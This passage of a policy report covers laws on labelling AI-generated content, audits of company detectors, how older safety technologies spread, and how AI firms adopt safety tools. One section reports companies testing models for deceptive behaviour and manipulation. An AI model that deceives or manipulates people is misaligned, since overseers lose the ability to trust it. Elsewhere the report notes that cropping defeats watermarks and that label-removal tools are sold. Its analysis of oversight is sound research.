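The ban on stripping may require the biggest change. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the credentials from a video. A company can hardly claim not to know what its own upload system does, so its best defence would be that preserving the data isn't technically feasible. That defence is weak for still images, because Cloudflare already preserves credentials when it resizes images, but it is more plausible for video. LinkedIn shows the details in a panel but removes the manifest, which would probably satisfy the duty to let users inspect the data but could still break the ban on stripping.

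The law requires platforms to act only on data that follows a standards body's specification. Google's SynthID watermark doesn't seem to qualify, because it belongs to one company. A platform could therefore find a readable SynthID watermark in an image with no credential, leave the image unlabelled, and still comply. The unsigned IPTC field in Meta AI's images probably does qualify, because IPTC is an established standards body. However, platforms must show a reliable indication of AI use, and anyone can forge an unsigned field.

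The penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year of violating one duty, which is less than the cost of 70 reviewers at $30,000 each. The total would be several times higher if a court treated each broken duty as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, and they may also seek court orders, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). For a company with $150 billion in annual revenue, a court order to preserve credentials would matter far more than the fine.

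Washington state plans similar rules from January, and Gonzalez, writing for Compliance Week, expects Oregon and New York to follow.

### Asia's rules started earlier

China has required generators and platforms to label AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Generators must put a hidden label in the metadata of everything they produce and a visible one on anything that could confuse the public. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes how platforms must sort AI content into three groups: confirmed, if the metadata identifies it; declared, if the uploader says so; and suspected, if the platform finds other traces of AI. Platforms must add a visible notice to all three.

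India's rules took effect in February 2026. Large platforms there must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the post if it is. Unlike California, India therefore expects platforms to look for AI content even when a file carries no mark. South Korea's AI law has required AI companies to label their generators' output since January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines, and the law doesn't require platforms to label what other people post.

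| Law | Duties on generators | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark content: new systems from 2 August 2026, older ones from 2 December 2026 | None for content they only distribute |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35 | None | Reduce serious risks, with labels on deepfakes as one option, since 2023 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Add hidden marks and provide a checking tool, since 2 August 2026 | Detect, show and preserve provenance data, from 1 January 2027 |
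| China's labelling measures | Add hidden and some visible labels, since September 2025 | Check for AI content and label it, since September 2025 |
| India's IT rules | Label and mark content, since February 2026 | Ask uploaders, check their answers and label, since February 2026 |
| South Korea's AI law | Label content, since January 2026 | None |

### The public detectors of summer 2026

The first deadlines in Europe and California applied to AI generators, so their detectors are an early test of compliance. The table shows what four of the largest companies offered that summer, according to EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union.

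| Company | What the tool looked for | What it could check | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in content from Google's tools | Images, video and sound | Anyone through Gemini; separate website for journalists and early testers |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA data in content from OpenAI's tools | Images and sound, not video | Public website |
| Meta | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, sound and public web links | Public preview |
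| TikTok | C2PA data and watermarks from ByteDance's tools, including CapCut and Dreamina | Images and video | Public preview |

Google's website has since opened to everyone and recognises several other companies' images.

In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for such tools from 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's original law. Besides the four above, they included Microsoft, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral and several makers of AI voices, avatars and music. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image made by that company's own generator.

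Indicator said the missing tools appeared to break current law. The apparent violation is clearer in California, where companies had to provide a detector immediately. The AI Act requires AI-generated content to be detectable, but the promise of a public tool comes from the voluntary code, and only six of the 13 companies appear on the Commission's November list of its signatories. Older systems also had until December to add marks.

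SB 1000 later made California's requirement easier to meet by letting a company direct users to another company's tool, if that tool can read the marks. Smaller AI companies could adopt a shared watermark and rely on its owner's detector. A company that offers neither its own tool nor another company's still breaks the law.

The existing tools also had trouble with ordinary edits. *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (Hiru News, 2026) reports that in July, Reuters made 40 images with Meta's new generator, Muse Image, and ran them through Meta's detector. The tool recognised all 40, but missed 22 of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and half of their original size. Meta said on its website that the tool could recognise cropped images, but replied to Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

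Cropping away more than half of a picture is a severe test, but people do it when they cut one face out of a group photograph. California requires hidden marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. If the watermark still fails this often, Meta would have to argue that nothing better is feasible. Google's reported results for SynthID would make that argument difficult, though the two companies may have tested different edits.

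### What China's first year shows

China has the longest record of enforcing duties on platforms, and the results are mixed. Many companies acted quickly. Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) introduced labels or detection tools as the rules took effect (Caixin Global, 2025).

Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates figures published by Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, for roughly the first four months of the rules. Generators had labelled more than 150 billion items, most of them presumably chatbot answers that nobody posted. The major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items.

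That is about 1.8 million notices a day across several of China's largest platforms combined. TikTok, which doesn't operate in China, recently averaged nearly 7 million a day alone. The two counts may use different definitions of a label, so they don't show that Chinese platforms miss more AI content. But the legal duty did not produce an unusually large number of labels. Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL, so even if every notice had been on a video, platforms would have labelled about 1.4% of uploads.

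Cost helps explain why the rules don't require more. Yu writes that officials chose metadata over watermarks because many smaller platforms couldn't handle watermarks, and that they decided not to make detection mandatory. OCPL says platforms must also label suspected AI content, which seems to conflict with Yu's account. The two accounts can both be true if platforms must act on the traces they find but don't have to find any particular share. OCPL points out that China has no binding standard for how much AI content a platform must catch.

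OCPL still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on RedNote and WeChat in June 2026, after several enforcement campaigns. People also sell tools that remove the labels. Artists often complained that their work was falsely flagged as AI-generated, and some livestreamed themselves drawing to prove that they had made their pictures.

Chinese regulators punish companies. They published a group of cases against platforms in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. In April, China Daily reports, they summoned the operators of CapCut, Dreamina and the AI character app Catbox, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. These three products mainly help people make content, so the April cases are weak evidence of how strictly China treats the platforms that distribute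 it.

### Did the deadlines cause the changes?

Companies released many tools shortly before or after a deadline, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the law prompted the releases, because companies also faced other pressures. The United States held midterm elections in November, and Meta named AI transparency as one of its priorities for them. In March, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, called for better detection. Users were also complaining about low-quality AI videos.

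Text watermarks are better evidence of the law's effect. OpenAI had developed one but hadn't released it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that its future models would watermark their text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason and said other signatories of the code would do the same. California's law doesn't cover text, and election deepfakes are mostly images, sound and video, so neither explains the decision nearly as well as the AI Act does. OpenAI's user survey had suggested that a company with a watermark could lose users to a competitor without one. The AI Act reduces that risk because it requires competitors to add marks too.

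According to OCPL, ByteDance puts a visible watermark on free users' videos in Dreamina, its Chinese video service. It leaves the watermark out by default in Seedance 2.0, its overseas service, which China's rules don't cover. The law therefore led to more visible watermarks, but Dreamina removes them for paying customers.

The design of the new detectors also suggests that companies built them because of the law. California requires each generator to provide a tool that recognises its own output, and most companies built exactly that, although a tool that checks any picture would be more useful to voters and journalists. They may have had little choice, since they often lack access to one another's watermarks. Google's decision to sign the European code is weaker evidence that the law prompted companies to act. PPC Land describes Google's announcement as openly critical of the code's rules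 in places, so Google probably didn't sign mainly out of enthusiasm for them.

The law explains less of what platforms did. YouTube began labelling undisclosed AI videos in May 2026, seven months before California's platform duties were due to start, and Article 50 did not require the labels. Snapchat refuses to recommend some AI videos, which none of the American or European rules described here require. Article 35 may have encouraged these changes, and companies often prepare for a law before it applies. But platforms also had commercial reasons to limit AI content that annoyed their users.

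Researchers could run a better test when California's platform duties begin in January 2027. They could post the same marked files from California and from a state without such a law, before and after that date, and check both the labels and the downloaded files. The law would be the obvious cause if platforms started preserving credentials only in California, but its effect would be harder to separate from other pressures if they changed their systems everywhere at once.

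### Little enforcement, and ways to comply on paper

No company is known to have paid a fine for failing to mark or label AI content under Article 50 or California's law, but the European rules have had little time to work. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December deadline, says that Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, began work only on 28 October. The office can inspect companies, order changes and impose fines. Common technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

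A separate European ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect the same day. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark content. Regulators with few staff may well pursue violations of the ban first.

California's SB 1000 gives companies a partial reprieve by ending any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the amended law allows. A company that did not offer a visible notice during the two months when the law required one therefore no longer faces liability for that failure.

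A generator can fully comply with the marking rule while someone who receives its picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency." The mark helps that person only if the messaging app reads it or they think to upload the picture to the right detector.

Platforms will have similar room to do the minimum. California lets them meet their duty to show provenance details by linking to another company's website. Few people are likely to follow such links, judging by how rarely Instagram's users tapped its "AI info" label. But the law requires the main facts to be shown "clearly and conspicuously", so how much platforms must do depends largely on how strictly the state interprets those words. A notice on the picture would meet that standard more easily than one behind a menu.

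### Can a government compel labels?

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts generally allow the government to require purely factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech if the requirement isn't too burdensome. They are more suspicious of laws that single out political speech or require a company to express a view on a disputed subject.

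In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued. The law exempted parody only if it was labeled in text as large as the largest text in the video, and the judge noted that such a label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. In 2025, the same judge struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230.

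The AI Transparency Act is easier to defend because it applies to every subject and doesn't require platforms to decide whether a video is deceptive. They mostly have to pass on a factual record that came with the file. A notice naming the generator that made an image is about as uncontroversial as a list of ingredients. Edited photographs are harder, because the platform must decide whether a record shows that AI "substantially altered" the picture, and the photographer may disagree.

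The EU tries to protect satire and art by letting their creators disclose AI use less prominently. Reed Smith reports that the Commission interprets this exception strictly and excludes purely informative or commercial content.

Labels can also threaten speech by exposing the speaker. California's law reduces this risk because the data it requires platforms to show cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. In China, a user may ask a generator for content without a visible label, but the company that runs it must keep a record of the request for at least six months and leave the hidden label in place. A dissident who wanted an unlabelled cartoon of an official would have to leave that record with a company that shares labelling information with the authorities.

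## What made earlier safety technologies spread?

The marking rules in Europe and California are only months old, so older safety technologies provide better evidence of how companies respond to pressure over many years. Encrypted web connections became almost universal in about five years, while a system for signing internet addresses has reached only about 5% of popular domains in two decades. Like Content Credentials, these technologies cost money to adopt, and much of the benefit went to people who didn't pay for them.

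### Matching known images of child abuse

In 2009 Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, which fingerprints known child abuse images. It finds copies even after resizing, cropping and colour changes, as *CaseLinker* (2026) explains. Microsoft first used it on its Bing search engine and cloud storage service, and Meta, X and Google later adopted it, according to *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024).

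Companies could adopt the tool at little cost. Microsoft offered it free to law enforcement and others working against abuse, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, maintains a database of fingerprints of illegal pictures, so companies can search for the pictures without collecting them.

*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) examined platforms' child safety reports and found that all the organisations surveyed scanned uploads this way, except Apple, Quora and possibly Omegle. Use was lower in a wider industry survey, the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, in which 37 of 57 member companies said they used PhotoDNA. Some used other tools instead or as well, but 13 had no way to match known videos, down from 17 a year earlier. These companies had chosen to join a child safety group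 and were describing their own work, so the rate across the whole industry is probably lower.

US law requires platforms to report child abuse images they find to NCMEC, but not to look for them. Companies could avoid the work of reporting by never searching, yet most large platforms search anyway, most likely because they don't want a reputation for hosting such images. Removing the images also doesn't drive away customers they want to keep.

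Stigma has not always been enough to get a safety technology adopted. In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would check pictures on users' devices before they were uploaded to its cloud storage. It dropped the plan after privacy objections.

Companies also accepted PhotoDNA despite its known weaknesses. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes attacks that alter an image so that the tool misses it, or create a harmless image that matches an illegal one. Similar flaws in credentials and watermarks are therefore a weak reason for platforms to reject these technologies completely.

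PhotoDNA can't find new images, so companies have added classifiers. The number of Tech Coalition members using image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, though some of the increase may come from new members. Companies can have staff privately check what a classifier flags before acting, while the public can see an AI label as soon as it is applied.

### Content ID: a lawsuit and a share of the revenue

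YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over copyright infringement. Music labels had threatened to sue too. A rights holder gives YouTube a reference recording, and YouTube compares the fingerprint of every upload with its database. If an upload matches, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or take advertising revenue from it.

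Rights holders choose to monetize more than 90% of Content ID claims. By July 2016 they had received over $2 billion, double the total two years earlier, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says It Has Now Paid Out $2 Billion Through Content ID* (2016). By the end of 2024 the total had passed $12 billion. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Claims rose to 2.5 billion in all of 2025.

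The lawsuit gave YouTube a reason to build the system. Both sides then had a reason to keep it, because a claimed video usually stays online and keeps earning revenue. This also means YouTube doesn't have to choose between its audience and the record labels. Labeling a video as AI-generated brings in no such revenue and may reduce engagement.

YouTube has also tolerated many errors in Content ID. In a preliminary draft, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested the system by uploading recordings and compositions whose copyright status they knew. The matching was generally accurate, but the system flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because the rights information in the database was incomplete or unverified. It flagged about 90% of works represented by major labels and only about 50% of others.

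YouTube uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims in 2025, but they still filed nearly 13 million disputes and won 67% of them. The low rate doesn't show that the other claims were right, since many people won't dispute a claim over a few cents of revenue. YouTube can handle this volume partly because the rights holder has to answer each dispute first. A platform would have to answer complaints about AI labels itself.

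The main beneficiaries were also few and well organised. About 7,700 partners had access to Content ID in the second half of 2023, and they made over 99% of all copyright claims and requests on YouTube, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Far more people are deceived by AI videos, but each loses too little to justify a billion-dollar lawsuit.

### HTTPS: free certificates and browser warnings

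Browsers have supported HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, since the 1990s, but each website needs a certificate to prove its identity. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, and administrators often needed more than an hour to install it, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019).

Let's Encrypt, a service run by a nonprofit, began offering free HTTPS certificates to the public in December 2015. Software on the web server requests, installs and renews them automatically. By January 2019 the service had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of pages Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% in about 2020, depending on the operating system.

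Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, credit it with much of the growth in the number of sites using HTTPS. They also found that many popular sites already had HTTPS. About 94,000 sites that stayed among the million most visited from 2015 to 2019 were using Let's Encrypt at the time of the study, and 75% of them had previously used another company's certificate. Let's Encrypt's free certificates therefore probably mattered most for smaller sites, while the share of pages loaded over HTTPS depends heavily on the largest ones.

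Those larger sites faced other pressures. Google had begun to rank sites with HTTPS slightly higher in search results. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox started warning people who typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that the number of top sites using HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. Several of these efforts overlapped, so the timing can't show which one mattered most. The effect of a White House order is easier to assess because the order covered a defined group of sites. 18F (2017), a US government technology office, reported that the share of executive-branch .gov domains using HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority after the order.

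The first sites to adopt HTTPS benefited immediately, because their visitors' browsers could already read certificates. Hosting companies then spread it to customers who did nothing. For example, the website builders Wix and Squarespace set up certificates for all their users' sites. A generator that adds credentials by default also spares its users any work, but the benefit disappears if the platform where they post the content strips the credentials.

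Browsers also increased the pressure in stages. Until most pages were encrypted, warnings about missing encryption would have annoyed everyone. Google waited until at least 95% of page loads on most systems were encrypted before planning a stricter warning. From October 2026, Chrome is due to ask users for permission before their first visit to any unencrypted public site. A similar warning for pictures without credentials would now appear on almost every picture.

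Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies whose sites still received the most unencrypted visits and found that for many of them, switching to encryption "simply has not received attention", though it wasn't especially hard. The same may be true of platforms that fail to read a common metadata field.

### DMARC: a rule that people obeyed on paper

Anyone can put a bank's address in the "From" line of an email. DMARC, a standard from the early 2010s, lets the bank publish instructions for receiving mail services to reject messages that fail authentication checks, treat them as suspicious, or do nothing.

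Few domain owners used DMARC at first. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) lists earlier measurements of the million most popular domains, in which DMARC adoption rose from 0.5% in 2014 to 5.1% in 2018. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending their users 5,000 or more emails a day would need a DMARC policy. The rules took effect during 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026). Senders who ignored the rules risked having their email rejected or sent to spam folders.

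EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid policies on 29.1% of 1.8 million popular domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but independent measurements also put adoption at about half in 2025. DMARC had therefore spread well beyond its early users before the new rules, which seem to have sped up adoption.

The rules, however, accepted a DMARC policy of taking no action on failing messages. Berezin reports in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that about 458,000 of the top million domains published a DMARC policy in July 2026, but only 46.9% of those, or about 21% of the million, called for quarantining or rejecting all failing messages. The most common policy, identical on 58,064 domains, requested neither action against forged messages nor reports of them.

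A US government order went further in 2017, telling civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC within a year and work up to rejecting failed messages. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Agencies have to follow government orders in a way that private companies don't, and these figures may include agencies that had not yet reached the strictest policy. Both cases suggest that a gatekeeper can get quick results, but that many organisations will do only what it demands. Platforms may respond the same way to California's requirement that they show provenance data.

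### DNSSEC: a signature that gets lost on the way

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a server. An attacker who forges a DNS response can send people to the wrong server. DNSSEC prevents this with digital signatures, and its current version dates from 2005.

For DNSSEC to work, the owner or DNS provider has to sign the domain's records. The registrar, which sold the domain name, normally passes a hash of the signing key to the registry that runs the ending, such as .com. The resolver, usually run by the user's internet provider, then has to check the signature. If any of these steps fails, the user gets no protection.

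*Mind the Gap* (2025) cites a study of 3.9 million popular domains, of which about 268,000 had published signing keys but only about 203,000 (5.2%) had the hash at the registry. At least 65,000 domains with keys had therefore not completed the chain. *Exploring the Ecosystem of DNS HTTPS Resource Records* (2024) found the same gap among domains using a newer type of DNS record. Fewer than 10% signed these records, and nearly half of the signed ones could not be validated because the hash was missing. Only 26% of the domains with signed records used the same company as registrar and DNS operator, so completing the chain often required two companies to cooperate. *Guardians of DNS Integrity* (2024) adds that only a few registrars had tried to make DNSSEC easier for their customers.

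A site that adopted DNSSEC early gained little. Its visitors were protected only if their resolvers checked signatures, and browsers didn't warn people about unsigned domains. A mistake could also make the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver did check. HTTPS reduced the need for DNSSEC, because a server at a forged address normally can't present a valid certificate for the real site.

Content Credentials have a similar weakness. Platforms are in the registrar's position, since they can break the chain and lose little by doing so.

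### Comparing the incentives

| Technology | Who paid? | Who gained? | Did an early adopter gain alone? | Could a gatekeeper impose it? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft for the tool, platforms for running it | Victims, and platforms protecting their reputation | Yes | Not directly: US law required reports, not searches | Hardly, because a test would need illegal images |
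| Content ID | YouTube, and rights holders who managed claims | Rights holders and YouTube | Yes | Rights holders could sue, and YouTube controlled uploads | Yes, by uploading music |
| HTTPS | Let's Encrypt's sponsors and website owners | Visitors and websites | Yes | Yes: browsers and, for its own sites, the US government | Yes, by visiting the site |
| DMARC | Domain owners | Email recipients and owners of forged addresses | Partly, if mail services followed the policy | Yes: large mail services | Yes, because policies are public |
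| DNSSEC | Domain owners, registrars and resolver operators | Internet users | Very little | None did so across the web | Signing yes, checking by resolvers less easily |
| Content Credentials | Generators, camera makers and platforms | Viewers, publishers and people shown in fakes | Some from labels, little from preserving credentials | No company has; California will from January 2027 | Yes for test files, no for the share of all AI posts labelled |

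Earlier safety technologies tended to spread when they benefited the first adopter or when a gatekeeper could penalize those who didn't adopt them, for example by refusing their email or showing browser warnings on their sites. DNSSEC had neither advantage, so domain owners had little reason to go first, like the platforms in the adoption game. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference. Most large platforms use PhotoDNA, which outsiders can hardly test, while DNSSEC spread less even though anyone can see which domains use it.

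The same pattern would explain why platforms show labels more readily than they preserve credentials, but not why Google and Meta failed to label files from their own generators.

The comparison also has important weaknesses. PhotoDNA looks for known abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most countries. "Made with AI" is not an illegal category and has no clear boundary, so a platform has to decide whether it covers a photo in which someone used AI to erase a stranger or sharpen a face. Photographers complain publicly about labels, while people who upload abuse images can't publicly object when a company removes the images. DMARC and DNSSEC involve far simpler decisions, because a mail service or resolver mostly follows rules that the domain owner has published.

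The five cases were also chosen because their histories are well known, and each outcome had several causes. With so few cases, other explanations would fit the table just as well. For example, the technologies that spread fastest may have been the easiest to automate. The two DMARC rules are better evidence because they concern the same technology, though they applied to very different organisations.

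The older technologies are a better guide for files labelled as entirely AI-made in a signed manifest, because the platform doesn't have to judge the picture itself.

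## Which AI safety tools do companies take up, and why?

Tools that make AI models safer, or easier for outsiders to check, are more comparable to provenance and detection tools than web encryption or email authentication are, because many of the same companies choose whether to use them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI decide how to handle credentials and watermarks, as well as how thoroughly to test a new model and how much to publish about the results.

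The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 to compare nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated overview by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts written safety frameworks across the industry. The table combines these two sources.

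| Tool | What it is | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Software that blocks dangerous requests to a model or dangerous answers from it | Anthropic and OpenAI use them; the index doesn't score them separately |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Tests before release of whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon | Five of nine companies reported biological or chemical tests |
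| System cards | Public documents on a model's abilities, risks and test results | The same five published risk results for their main models |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules on which risks a company tests for and what it does if a model is too dangerous | Five of nine companies; twelve across the industry by METR's count |
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders test the model, or check the company's own tests | At least four of nine use outside testers; none reported an independent review of its own tests |
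| Incident reporting | Telling the authorities or the public when a model causes serious harm or nearly does | No reliable count |

Incident reporting is hard to measure because a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have disclosed them. SB 53, a California law announced in September 2025, lets AI companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary.

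Companies test for some dangerous capabilities more than others. Five of the nine companies reported testing for deceptive behaviour, four for the ability to automate AI research, and three for manipulation. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its current main model helps people do something dangerous.

The evidence collected for the Future of Life Institute's index is more useful here than the index's letter grades. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and it grades companies partly on whether they answered its own survey and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its seven reviewers could also weight the evidence as they liked. The evidence covers only what companies disclosed, so a company may have run tests that the index doesn't record.

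### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

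They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Scores varied even more widely by promise. Each row below shows either one indicator or the average of several.

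| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Report inappropriate uses | 94% |
| Mark AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with governments | 13% |

Companies scored higher on marking AI content than on any of the other seven commitments, but half of them got a full score automatically because they had no models that made images or sound. The other eight companies averaged about 84%, which would still have put marking first. Six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee.

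Google and Meta both received full scores for marking AI-generated content, yet less than a year later their platforms regularly missed files from their own generators. The companies had promised to mark their models' output and develop tools for recognising it, but not to check everything users uploaded for marks, so both results can be true. The scores were also based on company documents rather than test files, and Indicator's March 2026 audit found gaps in Meta's marking.

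The low score for protecting model weights may understate how well companies protect them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores they describe. Eleven companies scored zero, but some of them mostly don't develop models, and others may have good security that they keep secret to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy can't explain the low score for rewarding people who report flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it.

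The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but the first group may already have been doing more of this work.

### Transparency and the Seoul frameworks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the energy used to train a model to how they handle misuse. Two of the researchers had also worked on the White House study, and the methods are similar. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

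The average had been 58 in 2024, but changes to the index exaggerate the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and introduced 55 new ones. It also made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

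Scores also depend partly on how much work a company puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own transparency report scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to gather.

The five companies in the transparency index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. But in the White House study, the forum's six members took the top six places. The results may differ because much of the index concerns training data and computing power, which the White House commitments didn't cover.

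A third set of promises dates from May 2024, when 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. If all twelve companies in METR's count had signed, 60% of the 20 signatories had published a framework.

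The number of frameworks is a poor measure of what they contain. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the published frameworks rarely included a numerical threshold for stronger safeguards. xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release the model.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

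### Do companies choose the tools that help themselves?

One possible explanation is that companies quickly adopt tools that protect their own products or sales, and neglect tools that mainly help outsiders or work only if rivals use them too.

The promises on reporting fit this pattern well. All 16 companies in the White House study described what their models could do, which also advertises them. But OpenAI, which scored highest, did not get the point for reporting its models' limitations.

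Outside evaluation follows the same pattern. Testers who find a flaw before release help the company fix it. An outside review of whether the company's own safety tests were good enough mainly helps regulators and the public, and could force the company to delay a release. At least four of the nine companies in the 2026 index used outside testers, but none reported an outside review of its own safety tests.

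The weakened pause pledges are the clearest case of companies' safety decisions depending on what their rivals do. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that continue. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. OpenAI's unreleased text watermark raised a similar problem.

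Other cases fit this pattern poorly. Marking AI content mostly helps viewers and platforms, yet it got the highest score of the eight White House commitments. This may be partly because C2PA had already written a standard and companies can mark their own images with little effort. Rewards for reporting flaws should protect a company's own product, yet half of the 16 companies scored zero on them. By June 2026 several leading developers offered such rewards, so some companies may just have been slow in 2024.

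Companies have also done expensive safety work before any law required it. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 would help with weapons. While training the model, Anthropic also experimented with reducing its skill at cyberattacks, even though some customers would pay for related skills. Earlier in 2026, the company gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

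Almost any safety measure protects a company's reputation to some extent, so defending the hypothesis by saying that all of this protects Anthropic's reputation would make it fit every result. It could then no longer predict which tools companies take up. A fair test would classify each tool by who benefits before anyone looked at the take-up figures. The comparison here was made afterwards, which makes a good fit easier to find.

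Some of the expensive work has also proved hard to sustain. Anthropic ran controlled trials to measure how much Claude Opus 4.6 could help people with biology, but did not do so for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not reported such a trial in its system cards since GPT-5. Anthropic may have seen little need to repeat its trials on a fairly similar model, but no law or customer seems to have required them.

### Convictions, customers and expected laws

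Differences between similar companies suggest that leaders' convictions matter. Anthropic and xAI both sell chatbots and access to their models, so they face much the same commercial pressures. Yet Anthropic tested its main model for many more dangers than xAI did, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly attributes disclosure mainly to each company's own priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives.

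Conviction can't be the whole explanation, because a generally responsible company should do well in every study. IBM led the transparency index but scored only 53% on the White House promises, including zero for protecting model weights. OpenAI led the White House study but came second to last in the transparency index among the six companies scored in all three editions. Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge suggests that convictions weaken when keeping a promise means falling behind.

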